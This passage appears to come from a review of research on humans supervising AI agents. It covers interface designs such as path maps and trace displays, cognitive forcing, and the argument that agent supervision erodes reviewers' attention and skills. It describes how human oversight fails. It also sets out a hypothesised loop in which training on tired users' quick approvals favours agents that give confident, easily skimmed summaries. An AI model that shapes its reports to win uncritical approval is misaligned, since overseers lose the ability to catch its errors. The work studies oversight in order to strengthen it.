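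The researchers call the change in weight of advice "very large", with an effect size of −0.63. On their scale, large effects start at 0.3, whereas the study of trace displays put that threshold at 0.8, so the two studies' labels aren't comparable.

The design also favoured the path map, because the researchers always chose an extreme result for the single analysis. They could therefore show that one defensible analysis can mislead people, but not how often this would happen with an ordinary agent. Someone who sees only one result has good reason to move towards it, and the median of nine analyses is not necessarily the right answer.

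Still, people seem to need help thinking of alternatives. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific statistical model or variable to add. This fits the farming trial, in which analysts mostly took the option the agent favoured and the agent rarely explained the case against it. A path map would have shown them the other options, though nobody has tested one in that setting.

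People took 138 seconds longer on average when they saw more analyses. On nine-point scales, they rated the material 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more demanding. They also reported slightly more of the useful mental effort that goes with learning, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Showing three alternative analyses may be enough. Showing nine instead of three seemed to reduce the weight on extreme results a little further, by 0.08, while adding about 26 seconds and making the task feel somewhat harder. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and all of its intervals include zero. The three analyses were the lowest, middle and highest of the nine, so an agent would still have to run all nine to know which three to show.

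Users who can choose among analyses may pick the one that best matches what they already believe, as one participant did when the results conflicted. A manager who wanted to drop supplier D could use a path map to find the definition of "late" that made D look worst.

### Explanations, forced thinking and the cost of both

Researchers were trying to reduce over-reliance on AI well before agents became common, mostly by explaining its answers. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking an answer much easier than doing the task. Trace displays have the same difficulty, because a tidy account of the agent's process can be easy to read but may do little to help users check whether the agent carried out each step properly.

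Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that it can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes systems that ask users to record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, let them decide whether and when to see it, or ask what evidence would change their mind. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

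Requiring people to answer first suits a single decision better than a long job. But the manager could have taken a minute to write down which supplier she expected to come out worst, and why, without ranking them all herself. A page that made supplier B look punctual would then have contradicted her note and given her a reason to open the spreadsheet.

Whether such measures are worth the time depends on the stakes. With the numbers used earlier for the supplier analysis, each percentage point added to the manager's chance of catching an error saves her about two minutes on average. A path map that takes an extra 138 seconds to read would make up that time if it raised her chance by just over one percentage point. On a small job, missing an error might take up only ten minutes more than catching it. If the agent were just as reliable there, even a display that let her catch every error instead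 of none would save two minutes on average, less than the time needed to read it.

This calculation leaves out mental effort. Plan editing, Sidecar and path maps all made people feel they were working harder, and a tired user may check the next job less carefully. Designers therefore have good reason to save these displays for important choices, but an agent may not know which choices are important, as the blank dates showed.

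### Does agent design weaken human oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor displays are only part of the problem, because supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. Developers can't test everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to watch it as it runs. That person is usually the user, who must get their own work done while approving a stream of actions. Approval becomes routine, and people stop paying attention to what they approve. The agent also takes over the work that kept their skills and knowledge of the task fresh. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. As machines improve, operators get less practice but still have to take over in the rare and difficult cases.

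Training could make matters worse because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate agents. If they count a tired user's quick approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage even quicker approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop could occur but don't claim to have observed it.

They also answer three objections:

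- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.
- Better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that no display can cure the fatigue of a long session. Employers also need to provide breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI.
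- Better-aligned agents won't need supervision. They reply that nobody has built such agents, and that training on users' preferences won't produce them if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers.

The evidence against current interfaces is stronger than the evidence that agents erode people's skills. In the last trace study, people missed nearly half the errors with both the old display and the new one, even though they knew to look for them. The evidence on skills comes largely from studies of chatbots and earlier kinds of automation, and from people's own accounts. For example, one study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that developers who use agents get worse at reviewing code.

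In Anthropic's records of real use, experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often than new users did, which suggests that they had not simply become passive. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, similarly describes people who set limits in advance, plan with the agent and monitor its work as well as reviewing the result.

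But active users don't necessarily supervise an agent effectively. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on programmers supervising an agent, separates three kinds of oversight that people tend to confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they did to look for evidence. Effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a defect that the researchers had planted. Interrupting an agent is behavioural oversight, so the rate of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors got through. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such developers could interrupt often and still miss an error that wasn't in the plan and that the tests didn't cover.

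The interface experiments can't settle this dispute because sessions in the Sidecar, path-map and trace studies lasted only about an hour each, too short for anyone's skills to fade. The conditions were also unusual. Half the answers in the last trace study were wrong, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than they would have with an agent that failed once in 50 jobs. On the other hand, nobody lost money over a mistaken aquarium price, and people might check more carefully when their own money or reputation is at risk.

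An employer could run a more direct test by randomly choosing some staff to do part of their work without an agent, then planting the same errors in everyone's agent output six months later. If those staff caught more of the errors, that would be good evidence that relying on agents erodes people's ability to check the agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues already recommend routinely planting errors to notice when a reviewer needs a break or retraining, though they warn that employers could use the results to judge their staff.
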